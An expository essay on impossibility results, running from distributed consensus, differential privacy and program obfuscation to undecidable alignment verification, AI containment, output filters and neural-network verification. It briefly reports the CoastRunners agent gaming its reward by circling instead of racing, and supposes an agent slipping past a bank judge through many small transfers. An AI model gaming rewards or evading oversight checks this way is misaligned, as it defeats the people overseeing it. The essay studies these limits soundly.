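The theorem assumes nothing about timing, which is too pessimistic for most real networks. If every message arrived within a known time limit, a computer could wait that long and conclude that a silent computer had crashed. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies networks between these extremes. In one version, limits on message delays and on differences in computer speed exist, but nobody knows what they are. In another, the limits are known but hold only after some unknown time.

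A computer can cope with an unknown limit on message delay by waiting longer after each failed attempt. If messages take at most ten seconds and the computer waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 seconds, the fifth attempt gives every message time to arrive. A wait that is too short must never cause a wrong decision, so the protocol must guarantee agreement however late messages arrive and use the waits only to make progress.

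This changes what the solver may assume. Termination still depends on the network. If delays keep growing, the computers may never decide, and even on a well-behaved network nobody can predict when the calm period will begin. DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), the citation for a prize the paper won, credits the paper with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems.

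In 1996, Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg instead gave each computer a failure detector, a component that lists which of the others it suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong, and the detector may change it at any time. Consensus is possible if more than half of the computers keep running and the detectors meet two conditions. Every crashed computer must eventually be on every list permanently, and from some point on, at least one working computer must be on no list. That computer can then coordinate a decision because the others will keep waiting for it.

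A failure detector gives the solver an extra tool, but no program can provide one under the conditions of the original theorem. A program that could do so could also solve consensus, which the theorem proves impossible. The detector therefore has to rely on something the theorem leaves out, usually a time limit that is long enough most of the time. This leaves a gap when the detector fails to meet its conditions. *Failure Detection and Randomization* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2003) reduces this gap by adding coin flips. Its protocol is certain to terminate if the detector is accurate, and terminates with probability 1 if it is not.

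Hardware can also make agreement possible. Suppose all the computers share a reliable cable that carries one message at a time and delivers it to everyone. Each computer broadcasts its vote, and they all decide on whichever vote appeared first. This works however slow the computers are. Turek and Shasha list it among the conditions under which Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer found consensus possible in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*. But computers in different cities have no such cable. Writing software that puts everyone's messages in the same order doesn't avoid the theorem, because that software would itself solve consensus.

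### How Paxos and Raft live with the theorem

Paxos and Raft are two widely used protocols for keeping copies of data consistent. Both guarantee that working computers never disagree, but neither guarantees that they will reach a decision. Michael summarizes this as "Paxos doesn't save us" in *Randomized Consensus*, a set of lecture slides.

In both protocols, one computer acts as leader and proposes a value, which becomes final once more than half of the computers have accepted it. Any two majorities share a computer, so a new leader that contacts a majority will receive any value that may already be final, and must keep it. Agreement therefore holds even if several computers try to lead at once.

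Progress is less certain. In Paxos, a would-be leader first asks a majority of the computers to ignore attempts with lower numbers than its own. Suppose A makes attempt 1, and B makes attempt 2 before A has finished. The others reject A's proposal, so A tries again with number 3, which blocks B, and so on. If the timing is unlucky enough, this never ends, as in the proof. Raft makes such collisions rare by having each computer wait for a random time before it tries to become leader, so one usually starts well before the others. Both protocols also stop making decisions while more than half of the computers are down or out of contact.

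A bank can accept this, because a delayed transfer does much less harm than accounts that contradict each other. A designer of flight controls that must respond within a twentieth of a second could not accept it, and would have to pay for hardware and a network with known time limits.

### What impossibility results are for

Lynch explains in her survey that although impossibility results do not let computers do anything new, one of their uses is to show people when to stop looking for an algorithm. She admits that most developers will keep trying to build a system even after someone has proved that it is impossible. They may only want a system that works with a high enough probability.

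The proof can still change what designers say about their system. Lynch describes designers who learned that their system could not do what they thought it did. They kept the project and used the theorem to work out what they could truthfully claim. This effect seems to have been limited. Nearly 25 years after Lynch's survey, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, wrote in *Distributed Consensus* that clear statements of what systems guarantee were "something of a hopeful dream". He also warned that people often take the theorem to mean that consensus is impossible in general, when it concerns one exact problem under one exact set of conditions.

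To find such proofs, Lynch advises first trying a reduction from a problem already shown to be impossible. If that fails, she alternates between working on a proof and working on an algorithm, switching whenever she gets stuck. Working only on the proof is risky because the task may turn out to be possible. Work on each also helps the other, because the reason one algorithm fails may apply to every algorithm, and a gap in a proof may show what a working algorithm has to do. Christiano similarly alternates between alignment methods and stories about how they fail, although his stories are not proofs.

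The consensus theorem came from this way of working. Lynch and her colleagues first guessed that consensus was possible if there were enough computers relative to the number that might crash. They alternated between trying to prove this and looking for counterexamples, until one counterexample became the proof of the theorem.

In another case, Lynch, Yishay Mansour and Alan Fekete proved that computers cannot deliver messages reliably over an unreliable channel if they have only a limited supply of labels for their packets. Their proof assumed a fixed limit on how many packets each message needs when everything goes well. The assumption looked like a technicality, and they were trying to prove the result without it when another group found an algorithm that works with a limited supply of labels. The algorithm needs more and more packets for each new message, so it is useless in practice,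 but it showed that the impossibility result does not hold without the assumption.

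## Two definitions in cryptography that proved too strong

Ben-Or kept the goal of agreement almost unchanged and changed the model by letting the computers make random choices. Cryptographers have twice responded to an impossibility proof by changing the goal instead. The new goal for databases turned out to be close to what people had been worried about, but the one for hiding secrets inside programs looked almost useless for twelve years.

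### Dalenius's demand and the height of Terry Gross

A hospital may want to publish statistics about its patients without exposing any of them. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed a strict standard: access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. In *Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2006) presented a proof, found with Moni Naor, that no useful database can meet this standard.

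The demand was not obviously unreasonable, because encryption meets a very similar one. Five years after Dalenius, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined semantic security, under which someone who intercepts an encrypted message learns nothing about its content that they could not have learned without intercepting it.

In Dwork's example, people consider their exact height highly sensitive, and a database contains the average height of women of each nationality. Someone hears that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They learn little from this until they look up the average. If it is 66 inches, they now know that Gross is 64 inches tall. They needed the database to work this out, even though Gross may not be in it.

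The difficulty comes from what people already know. Ken (2015) points out in *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* that Dalenius's standard might be achievable if the database's answers were the only information anyone had.

The general proof uses answers from the database as the key to a code. Suppose a user can learn the answers to four yes-or-no questions from the database but cannot predict them, and that the answers are 0110. Someone who knows the whole database wants to leak a sensitive fact, written as 1011. They compare the two strings digit by digit and publish a 0 where the digits match and a 1 where they differ, which gives 1101. Anyone who has the answers can reverse this step and recover 1011. If all sixteen sets of answers were equally likely, everyone else would learn nothing from the published string, because it fits every possible fact equally well.

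Real answers are partly predictable, so the proof first condenses them into a shorter key that looks random. Adding noise to the answers does not prevent the leak if they stay close to the truth, because the person leaking the fact also publishes error-correcting information that lets users with slightly different answers arrive at the same key.

This argument doesn't apply to encryption, because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. With a database, Dwork notes, the user and the attacker are the same person, so the attacker learns whatever the user learns. A database that returned nothing, or only random noise, would satisfy Dalenius's definition but would be useless.

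In the proof, the hint comes from someone who already knows the secret and who might therefore be blamed for the leak. But the hint about Gross's height could come from someone who has only seen her standing next to a woman of average height. A hospital that publishes averages cannot know which hints are in circulation, so it cannot promise that no one will combine its figures with a hint to learn a secret.

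### Differential privacy

The proof also suggested a replacement definition. Gross loses her privacy whether or not she is in the database, so withholding her data would not have protected her. Dwork therefore proposed comparing the database that includes a person's data with the same database without it, whereas Dalenius had compared a world that has the database with one that does not.

Let *K* be a randomised procedure that turns a data set into a published result. It gives ε-differential privacy if, for all data sets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in at most one person's entry, and for every set *S* of possible results,

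Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*].

Here e is about 2.718, and the number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Either data set can be *D*₁, so the limit applies in both directions. At ε = 0, the published result would have to be equally likely whatever the data were, so it would be useless. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 1.105 times as likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the published figures will lead an insurer to reject Gross if she stays out of the database. If she takes part, the chance is at most about 11%.

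Dalenius's standard requires that nobody learn anything about you from the published results, while Dwork's requires only that your taking part change the probability of each result very little. Dwork's guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, because that knowledge cannot change how likely the procedure was to publish each result.

An old survey technique called randomised response shows how a procedure can meet the definition. Each person asked a sensitive yes-or-no question secretly flips a coin. They answer truthfully if it lands heads, but if it lands tails they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. They therefore give the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

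Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says it with probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second, and the same ratio applies to saying "no". This ratio is e^ε, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who thought there was a 10% chance that a person's true answer was "yes" would raise that estimate only to 25% after hearing them say "yes".

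The survey still produces a usable total. If the true answer is "yes" for a share *p* of people, the expected share who say "yes" is 1/4 + *p*/2. When 350 out of 1,000 people say "yes", the best estimate of *p* is therefore 20%, or 200 people. The coin flips typically shift this estimate by about 27 people.

If people trust somebody to hold their true answers, much less noise is enough. Dwork's method computes the exact result and then adds noise in proportion to the most that one person could change it, which for a count is one. For ε = ln 3, each additional step of noise away from zero is a third as likely as the one before. A published count of 204 requires noise of 4 if the true count is 200 and 3 if it is 201, so 204 is three times as likely to be published when the true count is 201. At the same ε as the survey with coins, the published count is typically off by only about one person.

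The same method can publish a table of counts with no more noise in each cell, as long as each person belongs to only one cell. But the guarantee weakens for groups and for repeated answers. The factor can reach 3⁴ = 81 for a group of four, and it is also 81 for one person who answers the same question four times with fresh coin flips. Dwork expects the protection to break down for large groups, since the purpose of the database is to reveal facts about them.

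Differential privacy still allows people to be harmed by what a database reveals. A study may find that smokers are more likely to get a certain disease, and an insurer may then charge a known smoker more. The smoker would pay the same even if they had refused to take part. Dalenius's standard would have protected them, but only by preventing the study from telling anyone something new about smokers. Differential privacy also does not determine how small ε should be, so somebody has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable. It gives people deciding whether to fill in a questionnaire nearly the guarantee they want, but it does much less for anyone who wants to keep strangers from drawing conclusions about them.

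### Black-box obfuscation

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, first published in 2001) gives the example of Alice, who has discovered a fast way to factor numbers and wants to sell Bob a program that breaks RSA encryption without giving him the factoring method. Obfuscation could also turn a cipher with one secret key into a public-key system. Alice would publish an obfuscated program that encrypts with her key, and only she could decrypt the results. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman mentioned this idea in 1976 as a reason to believe that public-key encryption might be possible.

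Barak and colleagues made "nobody can understand it" exact by using the idea of a black box, which lets someone choose inputs and see the outputs but not look inside. An obfuscated program meets the standard if anything people can efficiently compute from its code, they could also efficiently compute from a black box. The program must also behave exactly like the original and be at most polynomially larger and slower. Because they wanted to prove impossibility, they used a very weak version of the standard, in which the attacker only tries to work out one yes-or-no fact about the program.

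They found programs that no obfuscator can protect even in this weak sense. In a slightly simplified version, the program contains two random passwords of 100 bits, α and β, and a secret. It has two modes:

- In the first, it takes a string. If the string is α it returns β, and otherwise it returns zeros.
- In the second, it takes the code of another program and runs that code on α. If the result is β, it prints the secret.

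Bob receives an obfuscated version of the program. He sets one copy to the first mode and gives that code to the second mode as input. The code still turns α into β however scrambled it is, so the program prints its secret even if Bob understands none of the code.

If Bob has only a black box, he has no code to hand over. He would have to write a program that turns α into β without knowing either password, and the box returns only zeros until he guesses α. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

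The difference is that code is something other programs can run, whereas a list of past inputs and outputs is not. Better scrambling cannot remove it. Barak and colleagues strengthened the example until anyone with any efficient program that behaves the same way could reconstruct the original source code in full. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time. (If inputs have a fixed length, the code may be too long for the program to accept. They needed additional cryptographic tools to handle that case.)

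The proof rules out an obfuscator that works for every program. It doesn't show that any program people actually use is impossible to protect, and Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived". One response is to narrow the set of programs an obfuscator must handle. Researchers have found ways to obfuscate programs that only check whether an input equals a stored password. But a limit on complexity would not easily exclude the impossible cases, because they can be as simple as many useful cryptographic programs. Barak and colleagues also built encryption schemes that are secure in normal use but reveal the key to anyone who receives a program that encrypts with it, so obfuscating an arbitrary cipher does not make it safe to publish.

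### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper proposed a weaker definition that the proof does not exclude. An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) must make programs of the same size that do the same thing look alike. Suppose two programs, padded to the same length, compute (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² and 4*xy*, which are equal for all numbers. If one program is chosen at random and obfuscated, no efficient method should be able to tell which it was with probability noticeably better than one half.

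The counterexample does not contradict this definition. Every program that behaves like Bob's also prints the secret when run on its own code, so the obfuscated versions can still look alike. Barak and colleagues also described a procedure that meets the new definition, except that it is far too slow. It lists all programs of the original's size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that behaves the same way, so two equivalent programs of the same size have identical obfuscated versions.

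It was much less clear what anyone could do with such an obfuscator. The definition doesn't cover programs that behave differently, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. For example, the slow procedure reveals Alice's factoring method if the first program in alphabetical order happens to display it plainly.

One encouraging result, known from the start, was that iO hides whatever any other obfuscator can hide. Suppose another obfuscator hides some fact about a program *P* by turning it into *P*′. Applying iO to *P*′ cannot reveal the fact, because an attacker who has *P*′ could have applied iO themselves. If we pad *P* with useless instructions until it is as long as *P*′, the two programs have the same length and behavior, so their iO versions look alike. The iO version of the padded *P* must therefore hide the fact too. But if no method can hide Alice's algorithm,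 iO cannot hide it either.

### How iO became useful

Nobody had a plausible and efficient way to build iO until 2013, when Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed one. Their method rewrites a program's instructions as random-looking matrices, and the randomness cancels out only when someone runs the whole computation in the right order. Its security depended on a new and complicated assumption.

Two days later, Brent Waters and Garg's co-author Amit Sahai posted a second paper, according to Innovation Toronto's *Researchers are hailing the new work as a watershed moment for cryptography*. They showed that iO could do much of what people had wanted from black boxes. The basic idea is that iO hides a secret if another program behaves the same way but does not contain the secret. An attacker cannot tell which of the two they have, so the version with the secret cannot help them find it.

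They used this idea to turn a cipher with a secret key into a public one, as Diffie and Hellman had imagined. Alice has a secret key for a function that turns any label into a string that looks random to everyone else. Her encryption program picks a random 128-bit seed and stretches it into a 256-bit label. It applies her function to the label, mixes the resulting string with the message and outputs the mixture together with the label. Alice can undo this, because she can recompute the string from the label. She publishes the program in obfuscated form, with her key inside. The argument that an intercepted message stays secret has three steps:

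1. Replace the label on the intercepted message with a truly random one. The attacker cannot notice, because stretched seeds look random. There are 2¹²⁸ seeds and 2²⁵⁶ possible labels, so almost certainly no seed produces the new label.
2. The published program will now never need the string for that label. Replace the key inside it with a "punctured" key, which works for every other label but not for this one. The program behaves exactly as before, so iO ensures that the attacker cannot notice this change either.
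3. The punctured key gives no clue to the missing string. To the attacker, the message is mixed with pure randomness.

In the last situation, the attacker can learn nothing about the message from the intercepted text. The attacker cannot distinguish the real situation from that one, so the text cannot help them in the real situation either. This method avoids the ciphers that Barak and colleagues designed to expose their own keys, because Alice has to choose a function whose key she can puncture.

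The weak point was then the construction. For years researchers proposed new versions, others broke many of them, and confidence fell until 2020, when Jain, Lin and Sahai proved in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (formally published in 2021) that iO exists if four problems that cryptographers had studied for other purposes are hard enough. Their survey *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (2022) uses only three assumptions. The first is that it is hard to solve a large system of linear equations when a small share of them contain random errors. The second is that a very simple procedure, in which each output digit depends on only a few input digits, can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. The third concerns certain groups built from elliptic curves.

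Like most security proofs in cryptography, this result is conditional, because nobody has proved that the three problems are hard. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) objected to "breathless" press coverage but agreed that the result was amazing and that its assumptions made sense in the real world.

### How practical iO is in 2026

Nobody can yet use iO to protect ordinary software. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025, last revised June 2026) describe iO as "far from practical". They estimate that their design makes one step, previously a major bottleneck, at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, so that it now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated running time. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO* reports that a team at the Ethereum Foundation has started writing working code. The team's plans for 2026 include obfuscation at 64 bits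 or more, but its roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, puts overall progress at 10%.

Theoretical work on efficiency has made more progress. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews methods for special cases, including one in which the size of the obfuscated program depends only on the part that must stay secret. For programs in general, the construction from well-studied assumptions still has a large overhead.

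A quantum computer could also break that construction, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Other designs might resist quantum attacks, but they rest on newer assumptions about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that many of these assumptions are already known to be false. Programmers who scramble code by ad hoc methods have not done better. In a 2021 contest, participants broke all 97 of the submitted obfuscated programs before the contest ended.

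### Why one replacement was easier to accept

In both cases researchers changed what counts as success, but they found the new definitions in different ways. The proof against Dalenius's demand showed that a person could be harmed without being in the database. Researchers could then distinguish the harm from taking part, which a database designer can limit, from the harm from people learning about the world. They already had methods of adding noise that limited the first kind. A survey participant can read the new definition and decide whether it covers the harms they feared.

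Barak and colleagues proposed iO because their proof did not rule it out, though they saw only "very slight" hope of achieving it. Alice needs more than the definition to know whether it protects her. If she wants to publish a way to encrypt messages to her, the argument by Sahai and Waters shows that it does. But to sell a program without revealing the factoring method inside it, she needs a separate argument that some equivalent program of the same size does not reveal the method, and she may not find such an argument.

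## Deciding whether an arbitrary program is aligned

Barak and colleagues showed that every general obfuscator fails, using a program that someone can run on its own code. In 1936 Alan Turing used a similar trick to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A few more steps show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it always behaves acceptably.

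A developer could use such a test to approve or reject an AI system before anyone ran it. But the precise statement behind the theorem sets a demanding standard for the test. Given a definition of acceptable behaviour and the code of any program that anyone could write, the test must always reach the right answer.

### From stopping to misbehaving

Suppose that H is a program that takes any program and any input and always works out whether the program would stop on that input. Someone could then write a program D that takes a piece of code and follows two rules:

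- if H finds that the code would stop when given itself as input, D runs forever;
- if H finds that the code would run forever, D stops.

When D runs on its own code, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. Running a program and waiting doesn't always settle the question, because a program that has run for a year may still stop the next day.

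Next, suppose that A is a program that always works out whether another program will ever do something unacceptable, such as emptying a customer's bank account. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. run T on I, sealed off so that T cannot affect anything outside;
2. empty the account.

The new program reaches the second step only if T stops. So we could use A to find out whether any given program stops on any given input, which is what H was supposed to do. Since H cannot exist, neither can A.

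For example, let T go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that there is no such number. A could not approve the new program without settling the conjecture.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no program can decide it for all programs. The proof uses the same construction. Suppose an idle program, which runs forever and does nothing, has the property, and some program B lacks it. Then a program that runs T on I and then behaves like B lacks the property exactly when T stops on I. If the idle program lacks the property, the proof uses a B that has it instead.

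The theorem does not cover questions about the code itself, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines. It also does not cover whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input, because anyone can check that by running it for that long.

### The theorem applied to AI

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses this construction to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine. The paper, which the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021, calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy cannot exist because it would need a program like A.

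Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) made the corresponding argument about alignment in the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. The peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* published a revised version as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that a judge already exists, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They then show that no verifier could tell, for every AI model, whether the judge would approve all of its outputs. Their proof describes a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. They acknowledge that the article restates established theorems in terms of AI.

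Some people draw much broader conclusions. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, for example, argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably.

### One program and an argument for it

The theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but someone who wants to build an aligned AI needs only one program and an argument that it behaves acceptably.

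Programmers already work this way. A type checker looks for operations that make no sense, such as dividing a word by a number. It typically rejects a program that contains such a line, even if the line could never run, and the programmer then rewrites the line. Nobody can write a checker that always works out which lines will run, so type checkers reject some harmless programs to catch all the faulty ones.

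Other tools, called verifiers, try to prove that a program never does some specified thing, and may return "unknown". *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition between these tools. C and Java can express any computation (given enough memory), so no verifier can decide this for every program written in them, but verifiers can still decide it for many.

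A similar compromise makes containment possible. A cautious control strategy could block any action it cannot prove harmless. The theorem shows only that such a strategy will sometimes block a harmless action. The contained machine would not be competitive if the strategy blocked almost everything useful, but the theorem does not show how often harmless actions would be blocked.

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss formal verification but argue that restricting the class of programs cannot help with superintelligence, because a superintelligent machine would be written in a language that can express any computation, could simulate any other program, and would take the state of the world as its input.

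The example of C shows that the language is not a problem in itself. The ability to simulate any program is not a problem in itself either. A program might run whatever code it receives and, if the code finishes, print "yes" or "no" depending on the result. Nobody can decide for every input whether it will print anything, but it is easy to prove that it never prints anything other than "yes" or "no". The containment proof needs a further assumption, that the machine can harm people and will run any program that makes it do so. Such a machine is obviously unsafe, and nobody needs to solve the halting problem to see that.

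The point about the state of the world is harder to answer. A proof that a program never harms anyone has to cover what happens after its output leaves the computer, and nobody has an exact description of that.

Alfonseca and colleagues also illustrate the difficulty with tiny Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a short table of rules and write on an endless tape. In 2016, people believed that about 40 machines with five states (roughly, five rows in the table) would never stop, but nobody had proved it. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues have since settled every one in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They enumerated 181,385,789 five-state machines, enough to cover all possible behaviours, and proved for each whether it stops when started on a blank tape. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that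 nobody would ever prove this.

The project's contributors wrote many "deciders", each of which recognises particular kinds of behaviour, so they did not need a general test. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes some that answer "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". Deciders resolved all but 13 of the machines, and contributors wrote an individual proof for each of the rest. One of the 13 settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument.

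However, the behavior of some individual programs cannot be proved from the standard axioms of set theory. One example is a 748-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in those axioms. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but by one of Gödel's theorems they cannot prove that it never stops. So a builder cannot assume that every safe program has a proof of its safety.

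A programmer who comes across a program like this can write a different one. AI developers are in a worse position, because they usually train a neural network first and investigate what it does afterwards. Rice's theorem does not show that trained networks are among the hard cases, but nobody designs them to make proofs about them easy.

### Systems built from proved parts

Melo and colleagues therefore want developers to build the guarantee into the system from the start. Developers would begin with a few components that have been proved acceptable and a few ways of combining them that preserve acceptability. Everything built that way is then acceptable too. For example, if every component outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the only way to combine components is to average their outputs, then every combination also outputs a number between 0 and 1. The solution then has to handle only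 programs built by the approved method, rather than all programs.

Their main example is a filter. The system runs a model, passes the output to the judge and replaces anything the judge rejects with a fallback the judge accepts. If a model is supposed to report a probability but outputs 1.3, the filter could change this to 1. The filter works even if nobody understands the model, but the model has to finish running, because otherwise there is no output to judge.

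A language model normally stops when it produces an end-of-text marker, and developers also limit the output length in case it never does. An agent that calls a language model repeatedly adds an outer loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a certain number of steps.

They also suggest giving the system a utility function with a penalty that grows over time, until continuing is always worse than stopping. This is much weaker than a counter because it works only if the system pursues that utility function, and whether it does is part of what the verifier was supposed to establish.

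They write that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if the number of steps has a fixed limit, because the system can then read only a limited amount of input and someone could in principle try every possibility. It isn't true if each run is only guaranteed to stop eventually. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run T on I for *n* steps and empty the bank account if T has stopped by then. Every run ends, but finding out whether any run empties the account means finding out whether T ever stops on I.

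Even with a fixed limit, trying every input is rarely practical. There are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible messages of 20 eight-bit characters. Melo and colleagues concede that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, and they propose keeping systems small enough to check in about 2⁸⁰ steps. At a billion steps a second, that many steps would take 38 million years. The filter avoids this problem because it checks only the outputs the model produces.

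The filter guarantees that the judge approves every output, but what the judge approves may be quite different from what people want. Melo and colleagues call writing the right judge "outer alignment", which they leave unsolved and describe as the main difficulty in practice. If a bank's judge approves any transfer below £100, an agent could still empty an account with a thousand transfers of £99. A judge of medical advice would have to predict what patients will do with the advice. Developers can train a judge instead of writing one, but then nobody has a proof about the judge. Anthropic took this approach with its Constitutional Classifiers, which block harmful outputs from language models.

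Even if every output passes the filter, the model behind it may still be trying to do something its designers never intended. A bank can accept this if it only wants its assistant to obey written limits, but the filter does not ensure that the assistant is trying to help.

### Exact verification of neural networks

A network that takes an input of fixed size and processes it in a fixed number of steps always stops, so questions about its outputs are decidable, although answering them may take too long.

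A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. Networks of these units can express 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "*x* or not *y* or *z*". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test networks built on this principle in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

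Here 1 means true and 0 means false. The example clause is false only when *x* = 0, *y* = 1 and *z* = 0. A unit that computes max(0, *y* − *x* − *z*) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. With one such unit for each clause, the sum of their outputs is zero exactly when every clause is true. The inputs could also be fractions, which the network needs to detect. Two units per variable can compute *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

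So the clauses can all be satisfied exactly when some input makes both totals zero. A fast method that answered such questions for every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Exact verification is therefore NP-hard. Restricting the class of programs makes verification decidable, but unless P = NP, every exact method will be too slow on some networks.

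Fast methods compute bounds on a network's output instead of its exact range. Suppose two units both output *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. A method that records only the range of each unit gives a range of −1 to 1, because it doesn't track that the units are equal. It therefore can't determine whether the result stays at or below 0.5. Splitting the inputs into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for each half, which proves that it does. The best current tools combine tighter bounds with this kind of splitting, but the number of pieces grows exponentially in the worst case.

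In the 2026 competition, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing and a wrong answer cost 150. These are some of the networks in the main track:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to check | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a range of situations | 186 |
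| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in this track, or about 94%, and the organisers counted one of its results as incorrect. A tool that two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code settled 3,108. But the teams propose the tasks and vote on which to include, so these figures do not show how often verification would succeed on a network built for another purpose.

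Verification can be slow even for networks trained to be verifiable. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 tasks each and up to 1,000 seconds per task. The verifier timed out on 5% of the tasks overall and on 14% for one of the larger networks.

Language models are much bigger. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as either of the small vision transformers. The competition's sentence classifiers use a language model to turn sentences into numbers, but the tools verify only the small network that processes those numbers.

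The tools can also be wrong. Three of them each returned more than 50 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold for the network as it runs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

### What no verifier can combine

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no method of certifying alignment can have three properties at once:

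- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system;
- completeness: it certifies every aligned system, for all possible inputs;
- tractability: its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system.

The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, with no sign of peer review. One of its two separate arguments for this conclusion uses the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks, which Agarwal credits to Guy Katz and colleagues (2017). The same argument uses Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and limited numerical precision are not strictly in that group, so for them the obstacle is NP-hardness.

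The other argument is that a fast verifier can test only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system might behave identically on all of them. Agarwal's example is a program that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. The program counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A verifier that tests no number between 0.04 and 0.06 can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06.

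This is a sound objection to relying on tests alone, the only option for an outside auditor who can't see a model's code. But Agarwal defines a verifier as something that receives the system itself, so it could read the threshold directly. Methods that compute bounds also examine the network's weights, and they can cover infinitely many inputs in one calculation. The argument therefore doesn't show that every fast verifier must be incomplete, although the NP-hardness argument still does if P ≠ NP.

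Agarwal also tested a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A simple bounding method could certify 49% of the region but not 64% or more. This failure is mostly due to the bounding method, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theorem. The 32 units divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 pieces, and the output changes linearly within each piece, so a computer could check the whole square exactly by evaluating the output at the corners of the pieces.

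Agarwal holds that a method can have any two of the three properties. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Bounding methods are sound and fast but certify only a limited region. Tests and scores are fast and can pass every system that does well on them, but they can also pass a misaligned one. Agarwal therefore asks anyone who claims a system is safe to state which inputs the claim covers, what specification the system meets and how likely the claim is to be wrong.

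## Learning what people value

Melo and colleagues' filter needs a judge that approves only what people want, and they left open how to write one. Developers often get such a standard wrong when they write it by hand. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI system trained to score points learned to score them by driving in circles and crashing, and it never finished the race. A program could instead learn what people want by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes someone's choices and looks for a reward function that explains them. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it.

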